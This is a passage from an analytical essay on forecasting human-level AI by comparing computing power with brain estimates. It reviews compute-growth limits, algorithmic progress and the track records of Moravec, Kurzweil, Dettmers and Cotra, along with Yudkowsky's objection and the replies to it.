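A larger budget makes up the shortfall in compute for a project that needs one very large computation, such as a training run, because the project pays once and every copy of the model benefits. A robot's computer, however, runs all day in a single robot, and doubling its FLOP/s by adding a second chip doubles its cost and power draw.

The Jetson T5000 robot computer draws up to 130 watts, and its sustained speed is about 22 doublings below Dettmers's estimate for the brain. Matching that estimate on one robot would take about four million modules and 550 megawatts. Matching Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s would take four modules and about 520 watts, which is a lot for a battery but not absurd. Only more efficient chips and better algorithms would reduce the power one robot needs.

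The same is true of cost. AI processing for Robocurve's bottle-standing system cost about 180 times what a worker would have been paid, a gap of 7.5 doublings. If hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, closing that gap takes 19 years. But models also become more efficient to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how fast the price of running open-weight models (models that anyone can download) fell at a fixed level of performance, and divided out the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports the result as about threefold a year. With that gain included, the cost gap closes in under four years. The estimate is for language models and may not hold for a model that has to interpret camera images and steer an arm.

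A larger training budget can also reduce the computation a robot needs for each task, for example through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. *GATE* reports that most such techniques shift the balance between training and running a model by at most one or two orders of magnitude, and that combining them rarely gains more than a few. One or two orders of magnitude, or about three to seven doublings, could easily close the gap between a T5000 and Carlsmith's figure, but not the gap between a T5000 and Dettmers's.

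### Why this growth has to slow

Some of the factors are close to their limits. Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a run of more than about nine months delays the product and uses ageing methods. Epoch AI expects the leading models to reach that length around 2027 on current trends. Once runs stop getting longer, growth falls from fivefold to 3.6-fold.

The leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the world's total within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in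 2023 but has since grown 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's figures.

Spending is a firmer limit on compute growth. For compute to keep quadrupling each year while price-performance rises 1.49-fold, AI companies and their suppliers would have to increase spending 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expects AI investment of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which at that rate would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of world output. That could happen only if AI had already made the world economy grow much faster.

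Construction takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about half a year, but that a $10 billion to $30 billion data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. It concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. So far its forecast looks too pessimistic. It assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but in 2026 OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times what it spent in 2025.

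Other supplies depend on a few producers. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of it from three companies, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Electricity may be even harder to secure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are approaching a gigawatt, so four more years at that rate would bring the largest to about 28 gigawatts, roughly what all the world's AI computing drew in 2026. Local opposition is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count showing that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents protested.

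Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless projects that the trend will last until 2030. The largest models that year would take several gigawatts of power, hundreds of billions of dollars, and about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models when the report appeared. The report also projects that companies will find enough training data by adding images, video and model-generated text. Whether there will be enough data for robots is less certain, because far less robot experience has been recorded.

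The 2026 evidence on financing is mixed. The five biggest builders of data centres were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in, so more of the money has to come from borrowing. Lenders have been willing to provide it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. But the chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt, and Google gave similar support to the loans for the buildings. On a smaller portion without Broadcom's backing, lenders asked for 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%, partly because they would also be repaid last. Financing probably won't stop growth in the next year or two, but this evidence doesn't settle whether lenders would supply ten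 times as much.

### If growth falls back to the pace of chips

A slowdown after 2030 doesn't affect Dettmers's original calculation, because at 4.5-fold annual growth his 21 doublings are complete well before then. It matters if a large gap remains today. The next table starts at the end of 2026. Its middle column assumes 4.5-fold annual growth until the end of 2030, which gives 8.7 doublings, and then one doubling every 2.5 years, the long-run pace of price-performance improvement.

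| Doublings still needed | 4.5-fold growth throughout | Chips' pace after 2030 | Chips' pace from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2029 | 2029 | 2039 |
| 10 | 2031 | 2034 | 2052 |
| 15 | 2033 | 2046 | 2064 |
| 21 | 2036 | 2061 | 2079 |

The slowdown adds no time to closing a gap of five doublings, but it adds 25 years to closing a gap of 21 doublings. The estimates in the middle column are a little pessimistic, because a company that stops raising its budget still adds new chips to its old ones for several years.

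Very few estimates of the brain's computing power put it that far beyond the biggest machines. Epoch AI puts the largest data centre, Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 GPUs. At a quarter of peak speed it sustains about 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, one and a half doublings below Dettmers's figure. A forecaster who expects to need 10^25 FLOP/s, enough to simulate the chemistry of every neuron, would need about 15 more doublings. The right-hand column applies to a robot that has to carry its own computer, if algorithms don't improve.

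### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year after budgets stopped growing, a gap of 21 doublings would close around 2034 instead of 2061. This assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on growth in compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption. Ho and colleagues (2024) had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models, removed improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. At that scale, all the changes they tested together improved efficiency less than tenfold. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold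 at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating that trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the change of design improved efficiency 352-fold, and all the improvements together 3,360-fold. Changes whose benefit grows with compute account for 88% of that progress, measured in doublings.

On this account, much of what looked like steady invention came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. If 88% of the yearly doublings in efficiency shrink in proportion to compute growth when it slows to the pace of chip improvement, a threefold yearly gain falls to about 1.4-fold. The 21 doublings would then be complete around 2038, four years later than if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute growth and 23 years earlier than if algorithms stopped improving.

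A large weakness of this evidence is that Gundlach's experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusion concerns runs at least 10,000 times larger. The experiments also left out improvements in training data and in the later stages of training, such as learning to reason. Ho thinks data explains much of the rest. He notes that models improved a good deal in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends on scale. One early distilled model kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But distillation needs a larger model to learn from, so it reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without creating new ones.

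### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, which could make the yearly gain itself grow. Cunningham and colleagues asked when progress would keep accelerating even with no more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
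- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- the number of points that better algorithms add. They use 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

Acceleration sustains itself if each point raises research output by more than 15%. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had sped up their work about fourfold, after a rise of 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, below the threshold, and Cunningham's team thinks the engineers overestimated the speed-up.

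The result depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. Using Ho's tenfold yearly gain instead of threefold doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the engineers' 9%. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the measured return. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also overstates the return if efficiency gains came mainly from larger training runs, as Gundlach's results suggest, because it attributes to researchers gains that came from more compute.

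Ho leans against expecting a runaway acceleration because he thinks compute will hold it back, but he gives a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. That would be about 17 doublings, which is most of Dettmers's gap. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes another limit, similar to the one in Amdahl's law. It summarises a July 2026 report in which the economist Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

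Robots might gain less than language models even if the acceleration comes. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as software and mathematics. An AI researcher can test a new training method thousands of times a day, but a robot learning to load a dishwasher has to practise on a real one or in a simulator that someone has made realistic enough.

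## Testing the method against its past forecasts

For more than 50 years, people have been forecasting human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain, so some of their predicted dates have passed. Most of these forecasters predicted hardware progress more accurately than AI progress.

### Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Dettmers

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He expected it to be a highly parallel network, somewhat like a brain. In 1970 he predicted it would arrive in 1993, give or take ten years. By 2003, the end of that range, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine was close to matching people's general intelligence.

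In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need 10^13 operations a second. (The 10^14 usually attributed to him is a later estimate.) He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10^13 before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Both happened early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of 1,100 Apple computers that ran LINPACK at just over 10^13 FLOP/s and cost about $5 million. By 2023 a $300 graphics card had a peak of 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

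Commentators disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the date to be 2010. Paul Christiano replied that this was uncharitable, and that Moravec's book seemed to expect AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, pointed to a passage that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. The AI forecast has clearly failed only if Yudkowsky's reading is right.

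In the late 1990s Moravec published a more detailed forecast for robots, in four generations ten years apart.

| Date | Instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3 × 10^9 | Lizard | Finding its way around and doing programmed chores |
| 2020 | 10^11 | Mouse | Learning from success and failure |
| 2030 | 3 × 10^12 | Monkey | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
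| 2040 | 10^14 | Human | Abstract reasoning |

That is 15 doublings in 30 years, or one every two years. He was too cautious about the hardware. The Jetson T5000, a robot computer from 2025, has a theoretical peak of about 2.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, above his figure for 2040. Even at a quarter of that peak, it would be about 20 times faster than he expected robots to be in 2030. But the robots are behind his schedule. Nobody was selling a general-purpose household robot in 2010, and robots in 2026 still drop objects.

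Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020 and AI to reach human level by 2029. The fastest supercomputer passed 10^16 FLOP/s on LINPACK in 2011, but his price forecast was wrong. The RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 at $1,599, provides about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000. That is nearly 200 times less than he forecast, a gap that would take about 19 years to close at 2.5 years per doubling. His date for human-level AI is still three years away. If he is right about it, human-level AI will have arrived without the cheap hardware he expected, because AI companies run their models in data centres instead of on personal computers.

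In his 2015 reply, Dettmers complained that Kurzweil had never updated his neuroscience, and estimated that researchers in 2005 had less than 1% of the knowledge they had in 2015. The earliest of Dettmers's three dates, 2037, has not yet arrived. He later told a reader that AGI would take at least a century.

One of his shorter-term forecasts has failed. He wrote that he could look at a plant he couldn't name and judge its age and how much water and sun it needed, and that deep learning "will not do this for quite some time". By 2023, chatbots that accept photographs could answer such questions. At that time, the best supercomputer on his preferred benchmark was still 16 doublings short of his estimate for the brain.

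### Dettmers's gap in 2026

On HPCG, the benchmark Dettmers chose, LineShine's 22 petaflops was still the best score in November 2026, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Dettmers's estimate for the brain, 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is about 49,000 times that score, or 15.6 doublings.

By this measure his forecast is on track. The best score was 0.58 petaflops in 2013 and has doubled 5.2 times in the 13 years since, or once every 2.5 years. At that pace the remaining doublings would end around 2065, between his two later dates of 2053 and 2078.

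Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts each H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, its theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers, so the site's peak is 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2.7 times Dettmers's figure. The table compares the possible baselines.

| Machine and measure | FLOP/s | Doublings to 1.075 × 10^21 |
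|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 in 2013, HPCG | 5.8 × 10^14 | 20.8 |
| LineShine, HPCG | 2.2 × 10^16 | 15.6 |
| LineShine, LINPACK | 2.2 × 10^18 | 8.9 |
| Colossus 2, a quarter of its 16-bit peak | 3.7 × 10^20 | 1.6 |
| Colossus 2, 16-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^21 | passed |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit peak | 2.9 × 10^21 | passed |

LineShine's HPCG score and the 8-bit peak of Colossus 2 are 17 doublings apart. About 6.6 of these come from the benchmark, since LineShine is 100 times faster on LINPACK than on HPCG. Another 4.9 come from size, because LineShine draws 42 megawatts and the computers in Colossus 2 draw 1,246. The remaining 5.5 come from AI chips, which do low-precision arithmetic very quickly, and from counting peak speed instead of sustained speed.

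The right baseline depends on how the forecaster models the brain. Dettmers's model computes every synapse at every update. AI chips are best at this kind of dense, regular arithmetic, so the fair comparison is with the sustained speed of a large AI site, which is 1.6 doublings short. The HPCG benchmark, which uses scattered data with many zeros, is closer to a simulation that skips silent synapses. But Byrnes's corrections to Dettmers's model, which include skipping those synapses, reduce the requirement to about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and LineShine's HPCG score is already higher than that. A gap of 15.6 doublings remains only if the forecaster combines the dense brain model with the sparse benchmark.

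Colossus 2's total computing power overstates what a single job can usually use. Epoch AI warns that the buildings at a site may not be networked together, and owners usually divide a site among many jobs. OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips, which sustain about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s at a quarter of their 16-bit peak, four doublings short of Dettmers's figure. Four doublings is probably the best estimate of how far an AI company is today from running something as large as his brain model, and the gap is 1.6 doublings if the company uses its whole site.

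On this baseline his dates are much too late. According to Epoch AI's records, a site's 8-bit peak first passed his figure in March 2026, when a data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached the equivalent of 690,000 H100s. Sustaining his figure would take the equivalent of about 4.3 million H100s running at a quarter of their 16-bit peak. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres would have 3.7 million in January 2028, nine years before the earliest of his three dates.

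Dettmers was roughly right about the pace of supercomputers, but he wrongly assumed that the leading machine would stay about the same size. He called power consumption the biggest hurdle and asked how anyone could justify "a dedicated power plant for a supercomputer". AI companies now build data centres with their own power plants. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, more than 100 times as much as Tianhe-2. Supercomputers for science have lost out to these buyers. Tom's Hardware reports that only 27 new machines joined the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and that the ten fastest kept their places.

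### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, is the most thorough forecast of this kind. It forecasts transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

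Dettmers asked when a computer could run a brain. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, and her calculation has four inputs:

- the training compute that such a model would have needed with the algorithms of 2020;
- how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement;
- how quickly computing gets cheaper;
- how much the richest project would be willing to spend.

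The compute affordable in a given year is that year's spending multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys. The forecast date is the first year in which this exceeds the requirement.

Nobody knew how much computation training would take, so Cotra estimated it in several ways, which she called anchors. One was the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, which is 10^24 FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years. Another was the computation done by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, which comes to more than 10^40 FLOP, almost all of it in nematode worms. A third used the amount of information in the human genome. The rest, which got most of the weight, assumed an artificial neural network about as large as the brain and used measured trends to estimate how much training it would need. That amount depends on how long a task the model has to finish before it gets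 feedback, because longer tasks require more computation for each lesson. She considered tasks lasting from seconds to years.

Cotra combined the anchors into a probability for each year, with a median of about 2050. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 15% by 2030. The main reason was a change in what she thought the model needed to do, which had little to do with hardware. She had been picturing a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce the remaining abilities. That job is narrower, and much of it is coding tasks with quick feedback, so it should need a smaller model and shorter training tasks.

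Her forecasts have kept getting shorter. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The other two participants, who had spent similar amounts of time on the question, gave four years (Kokotajlo) and 40 years (Ege Erdil of Epoch AI). In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of the year, and 5% that an AI would outperform the leading human expert in every field. About a month later, in the newsletter's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. She had expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, but by February a model had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to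 over 100 hours.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong with Cotra's original date. He found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing, but had made a large error on algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, while according to Epoch AI's data the yearly gain was 200%, a tripling.

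Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 an image-recognition network needed 44 times less training compute to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, which means the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that nobody has achieved. Alexander attributes the error to her reliance on AlexNet, which was an easy target by 2019, and says efficiency improves much faster on hard targets. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other input.

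With her inputs, effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander puts the gap she had to cover at about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. With constant growth from 2020, compute would close that gap in 2042 at her rate or 2032 at the actual one. Her own date was later than 2042 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the first boom. Alexander also cites John Crox, who put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and got 2030 instead of 2043.

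By contrast, the choice of anchor mattered little. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors cancel out. Fast growth also makes errors in the estimated compute requirement less important. In *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critic who built a similar model reports that different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. A thousandfold error moves the date by 25 years if compute doubles every 2.5 years, but by only three if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

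Cotra's model also gave too little weight to early dates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that she should have used ranges instead of single values for how fast algorithms improve and computing prices fall. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

Some newer forecasts don't use the brain to estimate how much compute AI will need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that forecasts when an AI will be so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters estimate the effective compute this takes from the length of the tasks that existing AI models can complete.

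### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that no version of the method works. His essay is a series of imaginary conversations, the first a debate with Moravec in 1988. Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. Yudkowsky argues that brains and programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs tells us almost nothing about how much the other needs.

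He compares compute to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers turn energy into thought so differently. He argues that operations per second are just as useless for forecasting. The compute needed to build AI depends on how well people understand what they are building, and nobody can say how much it would take given what people will understand in some future year. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the forecasts obsolete.

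The similarity of the dates gives some reason for suspicion. Good's was 23 years ahead, Moravec's 22 on Yudkowsky's reading, Kurzweil's 24 and Cotra's 30, even though their brain estimates and methods differed enormously. Perhaps the forecasters chose inputs that gave a date they found believable.

### Replies to the objection

Carl Shulman, who has long worked on AI forecasting, replied that compute is still the best single guide. AI progress depends on computing power, researchers' work and time. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. He thought studies that separate the two attribute more of the progress to hardware. He also thought Moravec's methods were "looking pretty good", because the AI boom was happening at roughly the level of computing Moravec had considered necessary.

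Shulman, unlike Dettmers, doesn't need to know how much compute human-level AI requires, only the range in which the requirement probably lies. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere within the 12 orders of magnitude above today's level. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or about one order of magnitude, the chance of reaching the requirement is nearly 9% each year. If effective compute grows only as fast as chips improve, the chance is about 1% a year. On this view, AI is most likely to arrive while compute is growing rapidly, and a long wait becomes more likely if that growth stops first. Shulman wrote in 2021 that forecasters should concentrate their probability in the following decade or so.

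Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, defended Moravec on a narrower point, arguing that Moravec saw hardware only as a precondition and thought research could begin in earnest once enough computing was cheap. This reading fits what happened in 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom, on two gaming cards. The cards had a combined peak of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, within a factor of about three of Moravec's 1988 figure.

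Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that hardware matters so much. She asked whether ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 if given enough computing power. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, answered that every algorithm works well within a certain range of compute and then stops improving, and that new algorithms matter mostly because they let performance keep rising with compute. Kosoy was still unsure why the relation between compute and performance should stay smooth from one algorithm to the next.

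Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern chess program. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have provided far more than 1,000 times as much. By that measure, hardware contributed more. But the old programs could not have reached the 2015 standard of play on any realistic amount of hardware, so software mattered more for reaching new levels of play.

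Events since 2021 favour Shulman's view. Progress has come largely from bigger data centres and steady gains in efficiency, and Alexander finds no new method of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. The closest candidate is the models that arrived in 2024 and use extra computing to reason before they answer, but Alexander considers this too small a change to count. He gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that AI would probably come before 2050, whether through existing methods or new ones.

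But this success doesn't show that the older method works. Shulman's argument needs a wide range for the compute required and a good estimate of compute growth, whereas Moravec and Dettmers each compared one estimate of the brain's computing power with one machine. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that comparison.

### Applying the objection in both directions

Moravec's record weakens the arguments of both optimists and sceptics. The hardware he thought would be enough arrived decades ago without bringing human-level AI, which sceptics can use against optimists. But if brains and programs use computation so differently that matching the brain's computing power doesn't bring AI, then AI might also be possible with less computing power than the brain has.

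Someone can believe that brain-level computing is necessary for human-level AI but not sufficient, as gwern says Moravec did. But they can't consistently dismiss the conversion between brains and programs when it gives an early date and rely on it when it gives a late one. To show that this much computing is necessary, they need evidence that no program can do the same work with less.

The method can be tested against mathematics, where AI systems solved open problems in 2026. The developers keep the size of these systems secret, but a system that used a trillion weights for each token and wrote 100 tokens a second would run at 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, assuming two operations per weight. That is below Carlsmith's figure for the brain and about one five-millionth of Dettmers's. Even 1,000 copies running at once would be 12 doublings short of Dettmers's figure.

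Counting training compute doesn't close the gap either. A brain running at Dettmers's rate for thirty years would use about 10^30 FLOP. Training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26, so a training run ten times larger would still be 200 times short. Mathematical research therefore doesn't require as much compute as his figure, and in 2015 he would surely have counted such research as a sign of human-level intelligence.

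Robots, by contrast, still handled objects unreliably in 2026, even though the peak speed of their best on-board computers had passed both of Moravec's figures for the brain. Robots controlled by language models in data centres, with far more computing, were also unreliable. As in Moravec's forecast, enough computing by a low estimate did not produce the skill. Moravec also got the order of his robot generations wrong. He put abstract reasoning last, in 2040, even though the paradox named after him is that reasoning is easier for computers than physical skills, and it arrived before reliable object handling.

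A sceptic could respond by limiting the claim to physical skills. Evidence from robots can't refute that narrower claim, because no robot has ever had 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers's model puts nearly all of the brain's computation in the cerebellum, a region linked to movement, so perhaps movement takes much more computation than mathematics.

Dettmers can't easily accept this defence, because he argued that the cerebellum is crucial to abstract thought as well. If he is right, the mathematical results are evidence against his figure. The defence also conflicts with medical evidence. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without a cerebellum, the part of the brain to which Dettmers assigned almost all of its computing. Her walk was unsteady and her speech slurred, but she could walk and talk. If a person can do that without a cerebellum, the minimum for a capable robot is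 probably far below 10^21 as well.
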